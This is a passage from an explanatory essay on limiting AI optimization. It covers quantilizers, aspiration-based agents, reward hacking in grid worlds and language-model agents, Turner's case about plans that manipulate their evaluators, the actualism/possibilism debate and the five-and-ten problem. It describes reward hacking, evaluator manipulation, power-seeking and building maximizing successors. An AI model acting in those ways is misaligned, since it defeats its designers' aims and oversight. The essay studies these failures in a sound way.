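The guarantee is relative to the source, so it offers little protection unless the source is safe. The simplest source gives every action equal probability, but this is often a bad choice. In a traveling salesman problem with thousands of cities, for example, nearly all random tours are terrible, so even one in the top 1% is almost as long as the average.

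A uniform distribution can also be biased in ways that matter for safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules that tend to seek power, which roughly means keeping more outcomes within reach. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to nine, and a score ranks the ten rooms in random order. A uniform quantilizer has a 90% chance of drawing a room behind the second door, whatever q is. If the nine rooms stand for outcomes that an agent can reach only by acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, the agent would do one of those things under most possible scores.

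Human behavior is a more promising source for the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests training a language model on human text and then asking it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model might sometimes write as someone who only claims to be good, since that would also fit the request. It can also be so certain what a particular person would do next that the base distribution puts nearly all its probability on one action, which leaves almost nothing to select from.

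### Many choices in a row

The bound covers one draw. If the quantilizer in the million-dollar example makes 100 independent decisions with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The total expected harm is still at most 100 times what imitation would cause over the same decisions, provided that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision.

Choices that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and a person would be equally likely to do either. Even if the AI fully controls each trade, it makes no single choice more than twice as likely as in the base. But suppose another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the record as a program after a million minutes. The AI could then write any program it liked using only ordinary trades. Nobody expects a quantilizer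 to do this by accident, but small caps multiply, so a cap of 2 on each of a million choices permits a particular sequence to become 2 to the power of a million times as likely.

Alternatively, a quantilizer can draw a complete policy once and follow it, which keeps the cap at 1/q for the whole sequence. But selection then has to be very weak at each step. If a cap of 100 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each action can become only about 0.5% more likely. EMaQ got its large gains on the running robot by picking the best of five random actions at every step, which can make each action up to five times as likely.

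Listing every complete policy quickly becomes impossible because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. But if the harms add up over time, an efficient algorithm can find the right policy without listing them all, much as the 1962 algorithm avoids listing every tour.

### Building a successor

The broom that accepted any score of at least 0.999 might have built a maximizer to reach that score. According to MIRI, a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution made handing decisions to a maximizer very unlikely. If people would do so one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most one time in 10,000.

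That answer depends on what the people in the base distribution do for a living. Programmers often write optimization software. If 5% of a programmer's likely actions on some task involve running an optimizer, and those actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% will always run one.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one. When it considers changing its own code or building another agent, it judges the result by U, which rewards high scores rather than random draws, so a successor that maximized U would look better than one that quantilized. The cap still limits how often the quantilizer makes such a change, but it doesn't apply to the successor's actions.

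### How much selection adds to the source

Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to the generative model it samples from, because the cap applies to successes as well as disasters. Suppose the model solves a hard chemistry problem once in a million attempts. With q = 1%, the quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To make success likely, q must be around one in a million, and the cap would then allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

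Asking the model to write as an extremely capable scientist would make success more common in the base distribution, but also make that distribution less trustworthy. Jermyn worries that the model might imitate a brilliant biologist whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Selection also takes a lot of computing power. The obvious way to build a quantilizer is to draw 1/q candidates and keep the best, which is best-of-N with the same cap. This provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so ten bits take about 1,000 candidates and twenty bits take about a million. Jermyn suspects that a developer would get more from using the same computing power to train a larger model for longer.

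A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search without a generative model, not to make generative models themselves safer. They are intended for tasks where the source is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter expects that the extra computation can be avoided, perhaps by training a second model on the filtered answers, and considers an unsafe source the more serious problem.

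Each side is right about a different kind of task. Quantilizing works for the cauldron task because most people already do it well, so the quantilizer only has to drop the worst methods. But nobody needs an advanced AI for such tasks. The original hope was for systems that could do things people can't, and good actions for those tasks are rare in any human source.

### Tests

Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a quantilizing agent in small grid worlds. Each had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. A Q-learning agent found the corrupt tile and spent almost all its time there. Over a million steps, the quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward as the Q-learning agent and much more true reward.

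Its results varied much more from run to run, as one would expect of an agent that picks among high-reward tiles at random. If it is equally likely to settle on any of the four goal tiles or the corrupt one, its true reward averages 0.72, but in one run out of five it gets nothing. With a single goal tile, the average is 0.45. Everitt and colleagues found that the best cutoff depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer would not normally know.

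LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But some recent methods for language models come close to it, including Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to training. It replaces each answer's reward with u, the share of a reference model's answers that score lower. When its parameter β is 0.01, training makes only the top 5% of answers more likely, and when β is 0.001, only the top 1%.

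The ideal result of this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/β) and rescales, so no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%, and the same bound on expected cost. A trained network only approximates the ideal policy, so the bound applies only as far as the approximation is good.

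Yu and colleagues still choose the answer with the highest score, but they first subtract the penalty for unfamiliar answers described earlier. They want the penalty to be large enough that the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward. If they succeed, the chosen answer is worth at least its adjusted score, and maximizing is safe in that sense. This is a stricter requirement than a quantilizer's, because the penalty has to be large enough for every answer that might win, not just keep the average error across the source small.

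*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to simple grid worlds to test current language models. The agents still pursue the proxy reward at the expense of what the designer wanted, and the paper attributes this to capable models optimizing a proxy rather than to particular training choices. It proposes using the grids to reproduce the failure on demand and compare remedies, so they would suit a direct comparison of quantilizing with maximizing.

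### Plans that fool the evaluator

A quantilizer still uses a score to choose actions, but it searches less hard for the highest-scoring one. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner went further and argued against building agents that search all possible plans for the one an evaluator rates highest.

Suppose someone wants an AI to make diamonds. The AI proposes plans, and for each one a group of simulated humans spends 5,000 years working out how many diamonds it would produce. U is the number they report, and V is the number the plan would actually produce. A plan that doesn't mislead them can't score higher than V. But the possible plans include some long sequence of actions that would confuse or manipulate the simulated humans studying it, so that they stop early and report an enormous number. That plan's score is limited only by the largest number they can write down, so it ranks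 first.

The AI doesn't have to tamper with any equipment for this to happen, because the plan influences the judges as they read it. Careful judges don't help much, because the search is safe only if they don't badly overrate any plan in the domain, which is another claim about every member of a set. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, the set has 10 to the power of 100 members. A reader suggested that the judges could spend the first 4,999 years improving their own reasoning and refuse to rate any plan they weren't sure of. Turner replied that the AI would still find a way past them unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

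Turner's personal estimate was about a 95% chance that developers won't train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Turner isn't satisfied with quantilizing either, because it isn't clear which base distribution and cutoff would give plans that mostly produce diamonds.

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds rather than ratings. To explain the difference, Turner describes a mother who wants her son to work hard. One possible son wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. While they are young, the two behave alike. If the first becomes far more intelligent than his mother, he looks for flaws in her judgment, because a plan that exploits them gets the best rating. The second has no reason to exploit those flaws. If he notices that his friends'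 talk about a video game will distract him in class, he might walk away without asking which of all possible plans would get the highest rating.

Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is unlikely to come across a plan that exploits a flaw in her judgment, and she isn't looking for one. Turner also objects to only some uses of argmax. A system that scores one particular plan 1 and all others 0 can safely maximize that score, but it can only carry out a plan that its designer already had.

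Turner admits to not knowing how to instill such a value reliably, but points to people who care about working hard as evidence that it is possible. Some readers doubted the distinction itself. They thought that people also choose plans by scoring them internally, and that a preference for familiar plans is just one more factor in the score.

### The competition objection

Another reader objected that a developer who gives up argmax will lose to one who doesn't. If two AIs start with equal abilities and resources, the one that searches harder for the best plan should win, so a safe design that can't compete won't stay in use. Quantilizers face the same objection because they deliberately accept a lower score.

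Turner replied that this gets things backwards. An agent that searches every plan wastes computing power, then has to use more to defend its evaluation against the misleading plans it has found. A sensible agent chooses what to think about and ignores most possible plans.

Turner is right that no competitive system lists every plan. But an efficient search can still choose the same plan as an exhaustive one. The traveling salesman solver Concorde, for example, finds the shortest tour without listing them all. If an efficient planner discards only plans that provably score low, it keeps the misleading plans because they score high. The agent therefore needs some reason other than saving effort not to pursue them.

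The objection assumes that a higher score means better results, which isn't always true. More search does help in a traveling salesman problem or a game of chess, where the score is exact. But when Gao and colleagues used a flawed reward model to choose among more and more answers, the answers they picked eventually got worse. In that situation, a company that searched hardest would fall behind a more restrained competitor if customers could tell the difference.

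The reader who raised the objection also pointed out that people fall for scams and invent dangerous ideologies even though they don't search every plan. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so run into as many harmful ideas. Turner accepted that the risk would remain, but expected it to be far smaller for an agent that tries to avoid such ideas than for one that benefits from finding them.

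### Aiming for a target

In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues give the agent a target, or aspiration, instead of the goal of maximizing. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a chosen number. An agent told to reach at least that number could still maximize, since more would always be acceptable. Aiming for equality rules out maximizing whenever the target is below the maximum.

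Their introductory example is a trip to buy apples. Walking to the market always works, while public transport gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market, the agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. It first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could still get after each action, which is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.

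Suppose the target is 3. The agent could take public transport, because 3 lies within its range of 2 to 4. Since 3 is halfway up that range, the agent then aims for the halfway point of the next range. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so it aims for 4.5 and buys one or two packs with equal probability. It arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise gets nothing, so the average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, which equals the target. If no action's range contains the target, the agent chooses at random between an action whose range lies below the target and one whose range lies above it, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.

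The team proved that this procedure meets the target exactly if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target was achievable to begin with. But a plan that meets the target on average isn't necessarily sensible. An agent could also average three apples by tossing a coin between staying at home and buying six. The team warns that an AI asked to restore the climate to its earlier average temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

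Mickey would have the same problem. If the target is a 0.97 probability of a full cauldron, checked buckets meet it exactly. So does a broom that leaves the hose running 96.6% of the time and waits for rain the rest of the time. That broom floods the workshop about 92% of the time.

A target therefore isn't a safety measure by itself. But many policies can meet it, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much their results vary or how much they disturb the environment. If the target is three apples on average, walking and buying one pack always gives three, while public transport gives zero, three or six with equal probability. These safety criteria are also proxies, and pushing one to its extreme could cause the same problems as maximizing any other proxy. The ranges depend on estimates of the best and worst that could happen later, so the agent can still go wrong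 if it misestimates a maximum.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as three to four apples for less than five dollars, and the agent never combines the quantities into one score. The designer expresses any trade-offs through the shape of the region. The paper describes quantilizers as too restrictive for many applications because they require everything to be expressed as a single number.

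The more ambitious the target, the less freedom the agent has. Many policies average three apples, but only the policy of walking and buying two packs averages six. A user who keeps raising the target to get more out of the system eventually reaches the maximum, where the only policy left is the one a maximizer would choose.

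## Professor Procrastinate: which acts count as alternatives

Quantilizers and agents with a target need not choose the best available action. In moral philosophy, maximizing act consequentialism defines an act as right if and only if no alternative to it has a better outcome. The right acts are the argmax of V over A, where A is the set of alternatives and V(a) is the value of the outcome of act a. If a's outcome is strictly better than that of every other act in A, the agent ought to do a. Philosophers who discuss A usually assume that V is exactly right rather than a flawed proxy, but which acts count as right can still depend on which alternatives are in A.

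### One invitation and two lists

The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism", which adapts an earlier case by Holly Smith. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the second best is that he declines. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, because the review would then be very late or never appear. If he accepted, nothing would prevent him from writing the review, but he would keep putting it off and would not write it.

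Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0.

| Acts compared | Values | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0; 5 | Decline |
| Accept and write; accept and not write; decline | 10; 0; 5 | Accept and write |

Each list covers everything Professor Procrastinate can do about the invitation, and he can do only one thing on each list. But he can't follow both verdicts, because he can't write the review if he declines. Sen's property alpha doesn't resolve this conflict, since neither list is a subset of the other.

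The short list gives accepting a value of 0 because that is the value of what would happen if he accepted. If accepting were instead valued by the best outcome he could bring about after accepting, it would be worth 10 and would be the best option on the short list too. Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, shows that, in general, if every act takes the value of its best version, whether an act is right does not depend on which list is used. Jackson and Pargetter likewise separate how to evaluate options from how to select them, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

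### The case for declining

According to actualism, what a person ought to do now depends partly on what he would freely do later. Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining would lead to an outcome worth 5 and accepting would lead to one worth 0.

One argument for this view is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should, if asked, advise him to decline, and it would be odd if following good advice were wrong. The philosopher Fred Feldman replies that the best advice is sometimes false. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. An adult should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Similarly, the friend can't write the review, so the best the friend can do is get Procrastinate to decline, but it doesn't follow that declining is the best Procrastinate can do.

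Christopher Woodard argues from an example that involves neither advisers nor morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes his case of Smith, who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying. If Smith bought a ticket, he could board the plane but wouldn't, so buying one seems foolish. Michael Zimmerman, an opponent of actualism, answers that Smith controls whether he boards, just as Procrastinate controls whether he writes, so both should take the first step. Many people will still think Smith should not buy the ticket.

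The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from obligations because of their vices. A diligent professor with the same expertise and free time ought to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate escapes this obligation because he is lazy. The same reasoning applies to worse vices. Suppose a murderer could easily refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow, but would kill ten people tomorrow unless he killed one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

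Jackson and Pargetter can partly avoid this objection because their version of actualism gives Procrastinate two obligations. He ought to decline when the question is whether to accept, but he ought to accept and write when the question is what to do over the whole period. As *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) explains, they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do, because if he accepted and wrote, it would be true that he would write after accepting, and so he would have no obligation to decline.

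This reply requires Jackson and Pargetter to reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, since Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Their view also leaves him with two incompatible instructions when he answers the editor.

### The case for accepting

According to possibilism, a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action he could take over the rest of his life. Procrastinate could accept and write, so he ought to accept. His laziness may explain why he won't write, but it doesn't make him unable to. Nor can a person cancel an obligation by intending to do the job badly. Possibilism also preserves the principle that Jackson and Pargetter reject.

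The main objection is that possibilism can recommend a step that leads to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts as recommended but doesn't write, the result is 0, when declining would have produced 5. Even if accepting and not writing were worth −1,000,000, possibilism would still require him to accept, because the best course would still be worth 10.

Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, though he may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. In 1979, Michael McKinsey proposed a version of this distinction that ranks all the courses of action open to a person. Procrastinate's primary obligation would be to accept and write. If he isn't going to do both and is heading for the worst outcome, he has a secondary obligation to decline.

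The conditional obligation explains why declining seems sensible, but it relies on the fact that possibilism set aside, which is that Procrastinate won't write. He still has to decide whether to act on the unconditional obligation or the conditional one. If he accepts because he could write, he causes the worst outcome, and if he declines because he won't, he does what actualism recommends.

Possibilism can also be too lenient about bad character. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Andy, who could either play video games or read moral philosophy tonight, and could give money to charity tomorrow in either case. The two courses that include giving are equally good, and no other course is better. However, Andy will give only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play games, since he could still give tomorrow, while actualism requires him to read.

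### Courses a person can secure now

Holly Smith noticed in 1978 that actualism runs into trouble even when no later choice is involved. Jones is driving behind a slow truck in a tunnel. From best to worst, she can:

1. stay in her lane without accelerating
2. change lanes and accelerate
3. change lanes without accelerating
4. stay in her lane and accelerate, which would make her hit the truck

Jones is driving behind a truck and is going to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is changing lanes, it would be better to accelerate. Since she isn't accelerating, it would be better to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck. Each piece of advice treats something she is choosing now as fixed. Smith concluded that the theory should compare complete combinations of what Jones can do now, which favors staying in her lane without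 accelerating.

Douglas Portmore's securitism, published in 2011, extends this idea to the future. It compares only the courses of action that a person can secure now. She can secure a course if some intention she could form now, together with attitudes it is permissible for her to have, would result in her carrying it out.

The verdict on Procrastinate then depends on a detail that the original story leaves open. Perhaps he would fail to write no matter how firmly he resolved today to do it. Or perhaps a sincere decision today to accept and write would lead him to write, but if he accepted, he would do so without intending to write.

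| View | No present intention would make him write | Deciding now to write would work |
|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept |

Securitism handles the second case better than simple actualism does, because it doesn't let Procrastinate use his present insincerity as an excuse. In the first case, it treats his future laziness as a fact to plan around, much as it would treat someone else's laziness.

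The requirement about attitudes rules out further courses of action. Suppose the only way Doug can ensure at two o'clock that he eats a healthy dinner at six is to convince himself that his life depends on it. Portmore holds that Doug has no obligation to adopt this irrational belief, so at two o'clock he has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner. The restriction applies because the belief would be irrational, regardless of how good the dinner would be.

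Critics object that securitism still excuses vice, because becoming less reliable can remove an obligation. A mild procrastinator who could fix the problem with a firm decision must accept the invitation, while a hopeless one may decline. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) raises objections of this kind against Portmore.

Jacob Ross adds a case in which the verdict changes over time. Sally is a good person, but kidnappers will corrupt her character. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person five years from now, even though she will be able to refrain when the time comes. Securitism now permits a plan in which she kills one person, but it will forbid the killing then. Ross thinks a theory shouldn't permit now what it will forbid later. A securitist can answer that Sally can't now prevent the killing and should plan for it as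 she would for a stranger's crime.

### Options as decisions

The debate so far concerns what people ought to do given all the facts, including facts they don't know. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks instead what people ought to do given their beliefs. Like Schwarz, he requires that a person be able to take each of her options, and he adds that she must believe she can. He also requires that two people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options, since otherwise neither could work out what she ought to do.

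Physical actions don't meet these conditions. In Hedden's example, Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek that she can in fact cross, though she doubts it. Suppose that crossing is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 6 and being swept away is worth −100, and that she thinks she has a 90% chance of getting across if she tries. If "cross the creek" is an option, its expected value is 10, because crossing includes reaching the other side. The calculation leaves out the chance of drowning. Deciding to cross has an expected value of

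0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

so she should turn back. Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment.

Procrastinate's options include deciding to decline and deciding to accept. He believes that he won't write if he accepts, so he should decide to decline. According to Michael Bratman's theory of intention, he can't decide to accept and write, because he believes that he wouldn't carry out the decision. If Bratman is wrong and Procrastinate can make that decision, he still expects it to lead to an outcome worth 0. Whether he may rely on a prediction of his own choice is a further question. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) counts him among the cases of apparent irrationality, irresponsibility or bad faith.

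On Hedden's view, a person has only one list of options at a time, so there can't be conflicting verdicts based on a short list and a long one. Jackson and Pargetter's way of reconciling two obligations would not work here, because although Procrastinate could write the review and so make it false that he would not, he can't change what he believed when he answered the invitation.

Hedden argues that Professor Procrastinate can still deserve criticism even if this seems to excuse him again, though not for the decision itself. He may be weak-willed, or he may lack good evidence that he would put off the work. If his evidence is good but misleading, and he isn't to blame for that, he may decline and miss the best outcome without being irrational at any point.

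*Options must be external* (2020) argues that Hedden's conditions leave everyone with no options. Suppose a hidden demon would strike someone down just before he made a certain decision. He can't make that decision, even though his beliefs and desires may match those of someone with no demon. If people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, the decision isn't an option for either of them. Since a demon could block any decision, nobody has any options. The paper would keep the requirement that people be able to do whatever counts as an option for them, and drop the requirement that options depend only on a person's mental state.

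Hedden had considered such demons and replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whose decisions a demon would block. But then whether those demands apply would depend on something the person can't detect, which is the kind of dependence Hedden wanted to avoid.

### Bergström's problem

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström had found the underlying difficulty by 1966. In one of his examples, it would be best for Hamlet to marry Ophelia (value 3), second best not to marry (2) and worst to marry someone else (1). But if Hamlet married, he would marry someone else.

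If Hamlet's alternatives are marrying and not marrying, not marrying is better, by 2 to 1, so he ought not to marry. But if the list splits marrying into marrying Ophelia and marrying someone else, marrying Ophelia is best, so not marrying is wrong. Whether not marrying is obligatory or wrong therefore depends on how the alternatives are listed.

Bergström required the acts on a list to exclude each other and to cover everything the person can do. This answered a puzzle that Hector-Neri Castañeda published in 1968. Suppose a teacher ought to open the window and shut the door. If she ought to do each, and each must have a better outcome than every alternative, then opening the window must have a better outcome than shutting the door, and vice versa. Under Bergström's requirements, the two acts aren't alternatives, because she can do both. But both of Hamlet's lists meet these requirements,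 so we can't use them to choose between the lists.

A common solution, maximalism, is to compare only acts described as specifically as the person can control. Hamlet then ought to marry Ophelia. He also ought to marry, but only because he can't marry Ophelia otherwise. Like possibilism, maximalism can recommend an act that would turn out badly. If a person ought to drink a Coke, she ought to drink a soda, even if the soda she would drink is a Pepsi that makes her miserable. However, she can choose the Coke now, without relying on her later self.

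Gustafsson defends the opposite solution, which compares each act only with not doing it. On this view, Hamlet ought not to marry, and he also ought to marry Ophelia. He can't do both, but if he married Ophelia, marrying would lead to the best outcome, and the obligation not to marry would disappear.

Gustafsson uses the logic of "ought" to argue for these two-item lists. A person ought to do something exactly when not doing it would be wrong, so a theory should assess both doing it and not doing it. Hamlet's three-item list includes marrying Ophelia but not the act of not marrying her, which covers the other two items. A theory that uses only the longer list needs a separate rule to explain why not marrying her is wrong.

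Ross objects with the case of Ace, who is about to give his granddaughter a glass of arsenic by mistake. He could instead give her water, or bleach, which would injure but not kill her. If he didn't give her the bleach, he would give her the arsenic, so on Gustafsson's view he ought to give her the bleach. Gustafsson replies that Ace also ought to give her water, and that he can avoid all wrongdoing only by doing that. This reply identifies the right choice, but it still implies that Ace ought to give her the bleach as long as he is going to give her the arsenic, which is hard to accept.

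Jackson and Pargetter use both kinds of list, depending on the question. Gustafsson objects that this makes the same act both wrong and not wrong. In Hamlet's case, not marrying is wrong on the longer list and not wrong on the shorter one. Jackson and Pargetter could avoid the contradiction by giving "ought" two senses, but they would then have to explain why each sense goes with its own list.

### Why the values can't choose the list

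*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* questions whether it matters which list of alternatives we use. Everyone agrees that declining is better than accepting and not writing, and that accepting and writing is better than either. Perhaps people disagree only about which comparison the English word "ought" expresses. But Procrastinate has to answer the editor, and the two comparisons favor different answers. To choose between them, he needs to know whether his expected failure is a fact to plan around or something he should avoid.

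More accurate values wouldn't settle which acts count as Professor Procrastinate's alternatives. Even if the value of the finished review rose from 10 to a million, the actualist would still recommend that he decline, because he still wouldn't write it. The arguments for each list of alternatives depend on other considerations, such as what a person can do, what he controls now, what he can know about his options, or how "ought" works. A restriction on the alternatives therefore needs a justification that the ranking of outcomes doesn't provide.

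Sometimes the choice between the two lists makes no difference. If accepting and not writing the review were worth 6 rather than 0, accepting would be better than declining whether or not Procrastinate wrote the review, so both lists would favor accepting. The lists disagree here because declining is worth 5, which is more than accepting and not writing but less than accepting and writing.

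## The five-and-ten problem: valuing actions that will not be taken

Professor Procrastinate had to decide whether to plan around a prediction of what he would do later. An agent that can reason about its own program may be able to predict the choice it is making now. To show that one action is best, it needs a value for every alternative, even though it will take only one action. If it can prove that it won't take some action, ordinary logic lets it prove anything about what happens if it does.

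Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows both options, and its score measures exactly what the designer wants. Even so, a program that looks reasonable takes the $5.

The program searches for proofs of statements of the form

"if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. If its time runs out first, it takes the ten. It can read its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

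If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof and takes the five, even though the five is worth less. The proof contains no logical error, and the problem comes from what "if" means in it.

### Two meanings of "if"

Suppose a friend promises, "If it rains tomorrow, I'll drive you to work." If the day is dry, she hasn't broken her promise, whether or not she drives. The material conditional in logic treats "if" the same way. It is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is true whenever its first part is false.

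A counterfactual conditional is about what would have happened if something had been different. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him, but most people doubt the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Someone choosing between two bills wants to know what would happen if they took each one, but the agent's proofs are about material conditionals, whose truth can depend on which bill the agent takes.

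| Statement | If the agent takes the ten | If the agent takes the five |
|---|---|---|
| If it takes the ten, it gets $10 | true | true |
| If it takes the ten, it gets $0 | false | true |
| If it takes the five, it gets $5 | true | true |
| If it takes the five, it gets $0 | true | false |

The second statement is true for an agent that takes the five, but only because that agent leaves the ten on the table.

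### Löb's theorem

The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can express statements about what a program does and what the system itself can prove.

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is in fact provable. Löb answered the question in 1955 with a more general theorem. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. In symbols, with □S for "S is provable",

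□(□S → S) → □S.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove. As Inference explains, this is surprising because the statement holds for every S when the axioms are sound, so one might expect the system to prove all such statements about itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", and add "S is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that the original one doesn't prove S. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "S is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system proves S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so the original system proves S.

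### How the agent ends up with $5

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". The argument has seven steps.

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The environment pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as a material conditional.
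5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The system can prove this from the code of the agent and the environment.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The first five steps show only what would follow from a proof of S. Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the program contains a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". An agent with a rule like this for any action, however disastrous, will take that action.

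The agent's claim that the five beats every alternative depends on "if I take the ten, I get $0". But for an agent that takes the five, the material conditional "if I take the ten, I get y" is true for every y, including 10 and a million. Material conditionals therefore don't give an untaken action a single value to compare. The agent rejects the ten because of the $0 conditional, which is true only because the agent rejects the ten. Further thought won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid, and experience won't either, because the agent never takes the ten.

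Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes the five whenever it finds a suitable proof. A fairer program would look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each bill, then take the bill with the higher payoff. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove here.

But spurious proofs can be short too. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an environment that does a long calculation before paying out the $10. A proof of the correct payoff has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay the same length. Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that proof length could separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case where proof length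 gives the wrong answer.

An adversary could also exploit this weakness. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an agent that acts on proofs about its own behavior will do so whether it found the proof itself or an adversary supplied it.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed one repair, which Vladimir Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether the system proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action, a step Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

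The system can prove from the environment's code that taking the ten yields $10. Suppose it could also prove that taking the ten yields $0. The agent can't get both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove that taking the ten yields $0, and the only value the agent can find for the ten is $10.

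*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows that an agent can get the same protection from the order in which it searches for proofs. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. But some orders fail. Suppose the agent tries $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, so it wouldn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the ten, and it takes the five.

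Suppose instead that, for each action, the agent first looks for a proof that the action yields an infinite payoff. If it could prove that it won't take some action, that action would appear infinitely good, so the agent would take such an action and contradict the proof. A sound system therefore can't prove that the agent won't take a given action, and the agent records only correct payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proved that, in this model, a search order guarantees the best action in every environment only if it starts with a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff.

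Benson-Tilsen objects that the rule behind this guarantee seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he isn't sure that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. In both models, the agent also has an oracle that determines whether a statement has a proof, which no computer could do for every statement.

The protection doesn't extend to judging other programs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where the reward is 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". A proof-based method used to find this program's best option can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". It can therefore prove that "Medium" would yield 3, and may recommend it. They ask whether it even makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written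 on it would count as an agent.

### Setting the action from outside

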